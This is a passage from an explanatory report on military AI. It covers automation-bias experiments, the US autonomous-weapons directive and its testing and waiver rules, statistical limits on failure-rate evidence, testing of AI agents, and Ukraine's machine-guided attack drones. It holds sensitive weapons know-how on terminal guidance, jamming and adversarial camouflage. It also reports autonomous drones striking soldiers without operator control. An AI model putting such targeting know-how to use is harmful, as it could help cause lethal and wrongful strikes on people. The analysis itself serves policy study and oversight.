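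The West Point results seem to support training as a remedy, but the academy selects its cadets, and they were not randomly assigned to their education. They also got 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and took the test three years later. The adjusted estimates still show a large gap. In the same analysis, however, neither background in AI nor skill at the task predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear whether lessons about AI protected the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could even make things worse by giving beginners just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

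Another idea is to display how much confidence a system deserves. The aircraft experiments came closest to testing this, by varying how the adviser was described. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser, human or AI, was said to have been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was said to be still in testing. The young civilians changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets therefore took the description into account, but this didn't help them because it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A confidence score beside each target would have the same weakness if the software gave high scores to wrong answers in unfamiliar terrain, and it would mislead the operators who paid most attention to it.

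In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion to AI, and more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human sources. It is less certain whether explanations also curb overtrust. If more detail leads officers to approve more of the AI's strikes, decisions improve only if the additional strikes are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

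Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot gave its opinion, and most still reversed when it disagreed. A longer pause might do more if people could use it to look at the evidence again, but it would be little use to a crew with a minute to stop a missile.

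None of these experiments tested an independent second review, but its benefit would depend on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. If two officers each accept 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same wrong one 0.7 per cent of the time. If both are fooled by the same convincing picture on the same screen, the figure could stay close to 8.3 per cent. The second officer therefore needs separate evidence and should not know what the first one decided. A second opinion can also do harm. Holbrook's robot, which was supposed to be giving an independent assessment, made decisions worse because it had nothing to contribute.

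### Who decides what is trustworthy

Reliance depends on the user as well as the machine, so experts disagree about who should judge whether a system is trustworthy. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) argues that operators should. Plummer, a former Army officer who works for the advocacy group ARI, expects engineers to define trustworthiness as technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering and laboratory verification. Lawyers and officials would stress explanations and human approval, which Plummer thinks do more to ensure that someone takes the blame than to win wars. Operators stake their lives on the equipment and have seen radios pass every laboratory test and then overheat in the field. Plummer wants Congress to require an "operator trust assessment" before an AI system is produced or deployed.

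*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a philosophical case for relying on trained people even when they can't see how a system works. It argues that software may correctly identify an enemy combatant as a lawful target and still miss a moral reason to hold fire. Soldiers already train to size up a situation quickly, and designers can't train a system on every factor that might matter.

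Operators' confidence can be misplaced. Holbrook's participants thought highly of a robot that was guessing. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a series of 14 images with an AI's verdict on each, in either a military or a social-media setting. The AI raised at most one false alarm. Trust depended on when the false alarm came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging for a sequence to end well. A contractor could do the same when demonstrating a product to soldiers.

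Contractors want operators to trust their systems. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, spoke at a conference in September 2026 of the need to build trust so that airmen with only seconds to decide will "push that button". But several of Plummer's own criteria don't depend on anyone's confidence. Once operators have told them which conditions matter, testers can measure whether a system works with a poor data connection or fails gracefully.

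Pfaff judges how well a staff and its software fit their environment by asking whether the system presents relevant information without overloading its users, whether people and software together produce plausible explanations of what is happening, and whether feedback leads them to revise those explanations. Commanders would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle to notice when their understanding had begun to drift. The staff and software can make some mistakes and still fit their environment, just as predators "do not have to catch all the prey they chase". The comparison leaves out who is harmed, because a predator that misses goes hungry itself, but other people may die when an army misjudges a target.

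The fit between trust and reliability also depends on feedback, which Holbrook's participants never received and which commanders may not get for weeks after a strike, if at all. Without it, staff who assess their own fit are only reporting how confident they feel. To give operators a say in evaluating a system, examiners could score their decisions in exercises where the right answers are known and some bad recommendations have been planted. The system would pass if its users accepted the good advice and rejected the bad, regardless of how much they said they trusted it.

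## How autonomous weapons are tested and approved

Officials usually decide which machines soldiers get, partly based on test results. For autonomous weapons in the United States, they follow Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage.

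### What the directive requires

The directive begins by requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgment, a term officials deliberately left flexible. The Arms Control Association pointed out in 2023 that the revision again left the term unexplained, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called this a missed opportunity. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before launch may already have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual attack.

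The rules for the controls are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the system does, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. In 2003, a display that met these rules might have reminded the Patriot tactical director that his batteries were still in automatic mode.

The system then goes through verification, which checks whether it meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. A drone that is specified to recognise 95 per cent of tanks in clear photographs could pass verification but fail validation because smoke often obscures tanks on the battlefield.

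The military must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

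The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence". Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which doesn't mean never firing. One of the Pentagon's under secretaries oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. There is a good reason to omit them, because some errors do more harm than others. A jammer aimed at the wrong radar, for example, does less harm than a missile aimed at a bus. But without set thresholds, the officials who approve a weapon have to decide how much proof is enough.

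The definition of failure covers human error, confusing controls, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code. Under this definition, the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 was a system failure, even though an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The military has to collect data, watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings, and test modifications to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service explains that these modifications include changes the system makes to its own operation through machine learning.

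### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon is fielded, or put into operational use, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials examine the test results. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. On paper, a drone approved for the desert would need new approval for the jungle.

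Many weapons are exempt from this review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. A drone designed only to attack a formation its operator has selected would therefore be exempt, while a drone that may attack any tank of a certain model would need the review, even if both used the same recognition software.

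Another exemption covers operator-supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A new Patriot with an automatic mode would probably qualify. That is awkward because Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but such weapons are also the ones for which waiting for human approval is most dangerous. The directive also exempts supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming. All of these weapons must still be tested.

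The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing, but a weapon that receives a waiver can enter service without the senior officials checking that its tests were adequate.

Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers, under a provision recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The reports must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little publicly about which weapons have gone through the process, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is in practice.

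According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all. The 2023 revision was supposed to clear this up. Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the directive and co-wrote the aircraft study on automation bias, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

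### The 2026 revision and the British rules

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it, so some of the 2023 rules may have changed. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced initiatives to speed up the adoption of drones and AI while Congress considered safeguards.

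The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had properly analysed how the changes might increase the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also asked about software that recommends targets, which the 2023 directive covers only if it is part of a weapon system.

Britain's rules cover AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. The Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, published in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, applies to a program that recommends targets whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. The British rules require AI to be "demonstrably reliable" but don't specify a failure rate either. In both countries, officials have to decide how rarely each system may fail and how to show that it meets that standard.

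### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a weapon goes through *n* trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate might be zero, or it might have been lucky. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

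*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 3/*n* once *n* is reasonably large. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% (about 1 in 4) |
| 100 | 2.95% (about 1 in 34) |
| 300 | 0.99% (about 1 in 100) |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% (about 1 in 1,000) |
| 60,000 | 0.005% (about 1 in 20,000) |

A weapon that fails a quarter of the time can still pass ten demonstrations in a row. Showing that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

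Some weapons need a very low error rate. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. To show in advance that a new system would do better, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a friendly shootdown, which is more than the 41,000 flights in that year's entire air campaign.

The trials must also give the system chances to make the mistake being tested for. If a drone hits the right tank 3,000 times on an otherwise empty range, the results don't show how often it would hit a bus instead. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, acknowledge that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, which slows deployment and costs money. They think the delay and expense are justified because failure in combat could have such serious consequences.

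### Why war breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which soldiers will use the weapon, but both assumptions are less reliable in war.

Conditions change, as they did when Maven's models were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines. Testers can try to cover the likely conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, and day or night make 40 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 clean trials evenly over them, each combination gets 75, and the upper bound on the failure rate for each is 3.9 per cent. Bringing that bound below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take about 120,000 clean trials.

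Testers could run fewer trials if they could safely assume that a system that works in light fog and in heavy fog also works in moderate fog. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, the Dutch defence researchers Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) explain why such assumptions are risky. A common mathematical technique in mission planning assumes that small changes in the input produce small, predictable changes in the outcome, but military operations often change abruptly, and the data are noisy or incomplete. Their example concerns planning software, but testers rely on a similar assumption when they infer how a system will perform in conditions between those they tested.

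Test results are even less reliable against an enemy, because he doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 1,000 fools a weapon's image recognition. A tester who picks patterns at random will find a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on all his vehicles. He may also want the weapon to attack the wrong target. Gallego warns that adversaries could deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems, because the United States might lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident.

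Realistic trials include too few rare events to show how reliably a weapon handles them. If an ambulance convoy appears in one encounter out of 500, then 3,000 trials will include about six convoys. Even if the weapon handles all six correctly and has an excellent overall record, the upper bound on its failure rate with ambulances is still 39 per cent. Testers can stage more encounters with ambulances, but they can't do the same for rare events they haven't thought of.

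Errors can also be correlated. If 3,000 test images come from 30 flights, and the images from each flight are nearly identical, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials, with an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate. Errors can be correlated in combat too. An army that launches 1,000 drones with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 should expect about one failure. But because all the drones run the same software, the army might see no failures for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon, when the drones all meet the same decoy.

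Software updates also complicate testing. Strictly, 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. The directive requires "appropriate" testing after each change, which need not mean repeating every test. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. This helps against an enemy who adapts, but the more often engineers change the software, the less the old test results apply to the current version.

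### Testing AI agents

These problems are worse for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, use software tools and remember what they have done. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines whether such a promise can be kept.

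A review of 240 documented testing practices found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. Three concern whether testers can specify the system in advance. Testers assume that its possible behaviour has limits, that its inputs can be described, and that its connections to other systems stay fixed. Another three concern stability, namely that the system behaves repeatably, that its objectives don't shift, and that old evidence stays valid. The last two are that testers can predict how the whole system will behave from tests of its parts, and that a person can supervise it.

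An agent can break several of these assumptions in a single task. It chooses which databases to search, so testers cannot list its inputs beforehand. It also keeps a memory, so an agent that passed a test last week may behave differently today even though nobody has updated it. Small error rates also compound over a chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61 per cent of the time, if errors are independent and it never corrects them.

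Richard and colleagues argue that the main problem is the reasoning that connects test results to a decision. They break the case for a system into claims about what it must do, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims once the system is in the field. With agents, the claims may be clear and the tests well run, but the argument fails because the tested system differs too much from the fielded one. Officials could then complete every step of an approval process and still have little reason to expect the system to work.

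Richard and colleagues reviewed methods but did not test a military agent themselves. They also excluded simpler machine learning, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to a missile that recognises ships. They left human supervision to further research because assessing it requires experiments on people. This is a large gap because the directive's first requirement is about human judgment.

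### Partial remedies

Simulation is the obvious way to run thousands of trials. A computer can fly a virtual drone through 60,000 encounters overnight, and nobody gets hurt when it fails. Engineers increasingly use digital twins, which are detailed software models of particular physical systems. But 60,000 simulated trials without a failure only put a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator models mud unrealistically or makes the enemy too predictable, the real rate could be much higher. Testers can check the simulator's predictions against live tests, at least for conditions they can reproduce on a range.

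Developers can also claim that a weapon is reliable only within a bounded mission envelope, rather than everywhere. For example, the envelope might be attacking radars on ships in one stretch of open sea within 20 minutes of launch. If this reduces the 40 combinations of conditions to two, about 6,000 clean trials in total would be enough for a bound of 1 in 1,000 in each. Richard and colleagues think such narrow claims can be supported even for agents, if testing methods mature.

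The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the conditions it was approved for, but war puts pressure on such limits. The Army's early guidance told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode, for example, and that limit came under pressure when Iraq fired Scud missiles in 1991. The weapon or its operators also have to notice when conditions no longer match those in the approval, which can be as hard as the original task.

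Designers can enforce some limits in software. A run-time constraint checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks those that break a rule, such as firing outside a set area. The checking program can be much simpler than the AI it restrains, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly. But it can only enforce rules about things it can measure. No simple program can check whether a soldier is trying to surrender. Comparing coordinates with a map is easy, but the result is only reliable if the map is up to date and the enemy isn't falsifying the satellite navigation signal.

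Staged fielding means giving a weapon to a few units in low-risk roles and expanding its use if it performs well. This produces evidence from real operations, but slowly. Even 300 uses without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The early roles may also be so easy that success in them is little evidence of how the weapon will perform in later ones.

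Continuous monitoring extends testing and approval through the weapon's life. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an agent as "a continuing act". Under this approach, test evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. But monitoring often detects a problem only after it has done harm. If a weapon's failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, it will take 100 uses on average to see the first failure, which may kill someone. Monitors also have to find out what the weapon hit, because a strike on the wrong house looks like a success if nobody investigates.

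Browne and Bailey propose a framework for combining this evidence. The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their framework would also require a system to meet minimum standards on five criteria: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence from testing, governance, data quality, and user readiness.

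This would make it harder to call a system ready after one good demonstration. People would still have to judge what is good enough, as Browne and Bailey recognise. They say, for example, that whether a 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

### Who does the testing

All these methods need skilled testers with access to the system. Lindelauf and Meerveld complain that companies often keep their methods secret to protect their competitive advantage. They suggest contracts that let trusted government partners inspect a system while it stays closed to everyone else. The directive also requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit the technology, but a programme office whose contract lacks inspection rights may struggle to comply.

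The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's general testing policies were outdated. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares them with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, use digital twins and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

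GAO thinks better testing would speed up the delivery of weapons. As of June 2025, the Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but GAO thinks the tests tend to expose plans that were unrealistic from the start. Its report covers weapons in general, however, and practices that speed up the development of a conventional aircraft would not by themselves solve the problem of a deceptive enemy or an agent with a memory.

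The Pentagon has been cutting back its central oversight of testing. In May 2025 the secretary of defense told the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop functions that the law doesn't require and to cut civilian staff. Under Directive 3000.09, that office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for collecting data after they are fielded. A second memorandum, in November 2025, ordered less test oversight and simpler requirements. GAO had already finished its draft by then and did not assess the effects.

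In the 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to produce a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

### Wait for proof, or field and learn

Tests can't fully show how an autonomous weapon will perform in war, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that a military should not field a weapon whose behaviour it can't verify, and some proposed treaties would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. Lindelauf and Meerveld don't go that far, but they argue that fear of other states getting ahead should not drive armed forces to deploy AI. They think companies are mostly selling ideas and prototypes, and that armies that mistake these for finished products will end up with ineffective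 and irresponsible weapons.

Others argue that militaries should field such weapons in limited roles and learn from experience, as they always have. No army fires a new missile 3,000 times before buying it. Waiting also leads to deaths if the alternative is a drone that enemy jamming can stop or a ship that can't shoot down a salvo of missiles. The directive is closer to this view, since it requires the risk to be acceptable and explicitly does not require it to be as low as possible.

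Engineers can approve a missile after a few dozen firings because they understand the physics of its motor and know how its parts wear out. Browne and Bailey note that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Engineers have much less theory to predict how a neural network will behave in conditions they haven't tested, so they need to run more tests or give the weapon a narrower role.

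Some autonomous weapons can be given much narrower roles than others. A gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles far from shipping lanes faces a limited range of targets, and its crew will usually know within minutes whether it worked. There is a good case for fielding such a gun and learning from its use. A weapon that selects people as targets in a city faces conditions that nobody can list in full, and its victims may include civilians who never agreed to take part in a test. The army also won't learn from these attacks unless it sends people to find out who the victims were.

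## Machine-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones are the strongest practical case for fielding AI weapons and learning from their use. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from its camera. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million of them a year, and the armed forces were using more than 200,000 drones a month, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

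CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) explains why most attacks with these drones fail. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can block the signal too. The signal may also lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

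### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that flies the last part of an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot first flies the drone to the area by hand. If there is jamming on the way, a pilot using VGI-9, a common guidance system, can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming.

The pilot searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and flips a switch. On modules made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, a red square appears around the target and a small computer on the drone takes control. One algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. A pilot using VGI-9 can still nudge the drone towards the thinnest armour on a tank as long as the radio link works. The attack continues even if jamming cuts the link, because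 the camera and computer work without it.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a machine-guided attack on a building that human-piloted drones had missed. A pilot called Lipa handed control of a Bumblebee drone to its software. The drone lost its connection as it descended but still hit an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had harmed any Russian soldiers, though Lipa expected them to move.

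With terminal guidance, a person still decides whether to attack and what to target. The software only has to track a shape that the pilot has pointed out. A drone that finds its own targets also has to recognise them, so it can attack something it has mistaken for a target. Under the US directive, terminal guidance alone would probably not trigger a senior review.

Ukrainian forces have tried the more autonomous kind of drone at least once, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024. People who then flew other drones over the area found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) states that his statements are the only public evidence of such killings and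 that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation.

The Hornet, a longer-range drone, may already test that rule. It can select its own target once in Russian territory, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

### How much the guidance helps

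The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reported that machine guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have an interest in high numbers. These interviews are much weaker evidence than a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without machine guidance.

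CSIS describes the change as a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is right only if the starting rate was 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The starting rate also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that a Ukrainian official put the rate for manual drones in general at 30 to 50 per cent in 2024. A guided drone that hit 75 per cent of the time would succeed only about twice as often as a skilled pilot.

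Results for a single module are less impressive than the CSIS range. In *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan summarises a Le Monde report on The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which flies the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. The first ten test launches all hit. In combat, roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded, according to a pilot from another unit. Twenty strikes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If exactly ten hit, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent.

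The Fourth Law told the journalist Litnarovych in September 2025 that its system had made strikes two to four times as effective. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy* gives the company's figure as two to five times. DroneXL (2026) notes that the Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent comes from a sales pamphlet.

Figures from 2026 are scarce, and some don't measure the same thing as the CSIS range. UNITED24 Media gives success rates of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptors, which attack other aircraft. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems said its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, which is not a hit rate. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*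 (Steckler, 2026) still used the CSIS range in August 2026.

If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, it needs enough drones, *n*, that (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.1.

| Hit rate | Basis | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | CSIS, unguided, low end | 10 | 22 |
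| 20% | CSIS, unguided, high end | 5 | 11 |
| 40% | Skilled pilots, middle of range | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50% | TFL-1, first combat strikes | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | CSIS, guided, low end | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | CSIS, guided, high end | 1.25 | 2 |

A TFL-1 module costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. If a drone costs $1,000 and the module adds $100, each hit costs about $6,700 at a 15 per cent hit rate without the module, and $2,200 at a 50 per cent hit rate with it. At those prices, the module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15 to 16.5 per cent, so it would make economic sense even if the CSIS figures are far too high.

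Guidance also saves personnel, which Ukraine's army is short of. Russian forces hunt drone pilots, so a crew that needs fewer launches probably spends less time exposed. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective.

Some targets are out of reach without machine guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot called Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

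Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of all the drones it bought that year. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025. Longer-range drones followed in 2026 and began persistently striking Russian supply convoys that spring.

### What a hit rate leaves out

A guided drone's hit rate depends on whether people count every launch or only the attacks the software took over. In a hypothetical example, a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 crash or get lost before the pilot finds a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The software succeeded in 75 per cent of the attacks it took over, but only 45 per cent of launches ended in a hit. Both figures are correct, but a manufacturer would probably advertise the higher one.

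Weather can also hide failures, because a drone grounded by fog stops no one but isn't counted as a miss. The Institute for the Study of War reported that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk when rain or fog limited Ukrainian drone flights, compared with no more than ten otherwise.

Crews also choose which targets get a guided drone. If they use guidance mostly against tanks in open fields, the hit rate will be higher than it would be against infantry in woods. But they may instead save guided drones for targets protected by jammers, which would make guidance look worse than it is. Without a record of the conditions of each attack, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

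A guided drone may hit its target without destroying it. Ukrainian operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot. The tank may also be an inflatable decoy, in which case even a perfect hit wastes the drone. CSIS thinks AI can help to spot decoys and camouflage, but a Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, Russian forces put different paint and tyres on their aircraft, which could confuse image recognition.

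The largest omission is harm to the wrong people. Terminal guidance will follow a civilian van as accurately as a military one if the pilot selects it. It also removes an accidental safeguard, because a manually flown drone that loses its link will often miss, while a guided one continues towards its target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. If civilians come near the target in that time and jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the attack.

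### Whether the battlefield is a good test

Supporters of Ukraine's approach think combat is a better test than any peacetime trial, and American drones illustrate why. Skydio, a US manufacturer, designed its X2 drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners did not expect heavy jamming. Russian jamming disrupted the X2's communications. Skydio's teams then visited Ukraine more than 30 times, and their next model could resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The Switchblade, an American attack drone, also performed poorly in Ukraine, which Steckler blames on limited initial testing.

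Battlefield use also provides far more trials. Ukraine uses 3,000 drones in about half a day, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if none failed. Ukraine has also cut testing and approval for some uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, who had asked about the risk of fielding technology that fails, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

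Relying on soldiers' complaints works for failures they notice. Crews can usually tell when a drone misses, and they have good reason to complain because their lives may depend on the next one. If a drone kills the wrong person, the crew may never find out, and the victim's family can't report the fault to the manufacturer. The United States opened a formal investigation into the airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, but no army is likely to investigate every strike by a $1,000 drone.

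The company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to train AI drones, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). More footage won't necessarily reveal labelling errors. If someone labels a civilian van as a military one and nobody checks, the model will learn the mistake, and a test based on the same labels will score it as correct.

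Combat provides good evidence of whether a drone can survive jamming and stay locked on to a target, but not of how often it kills the wrong people. Crews could improve the evidence by logging every launch, including failures, and sending a second drone to inspect a random sample of strikes. Even then, an overhead camera often couldn't establish who had been inside a building.

### What developers say about human control

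Several Ukrainian developers and officers give practical reasons for keeping a person in control. A National Guard programmer called Jack told Euromaidan Press that systems which search, identify, decide and attack without supervision are "still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". Others worried that false positives could lead to friendly fire. These are good reasons today, but they will weaken as the software improves.

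The Fourth Law aims for full autonomy. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, describes a future in which a soldier presses a button in a smartphone app and the drone finds the target, drops explosives and assesses the damage. CSIS, however, found that Ukrainian forces want as much autonomy as is useful but would leave decisions to attack to people.

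Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts this division can last. He told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His criticism is weak for terminal guidance, since the pilot picks the target before the software takes over. It is much stronger for drones that propose targets for a pilot to approve, especially if one pilot has to supervise several of them.

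### Barriers to American adoption

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses drones as a case study of why the American military would struggle to copy Ukraine. He identifies eight barriers: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight.

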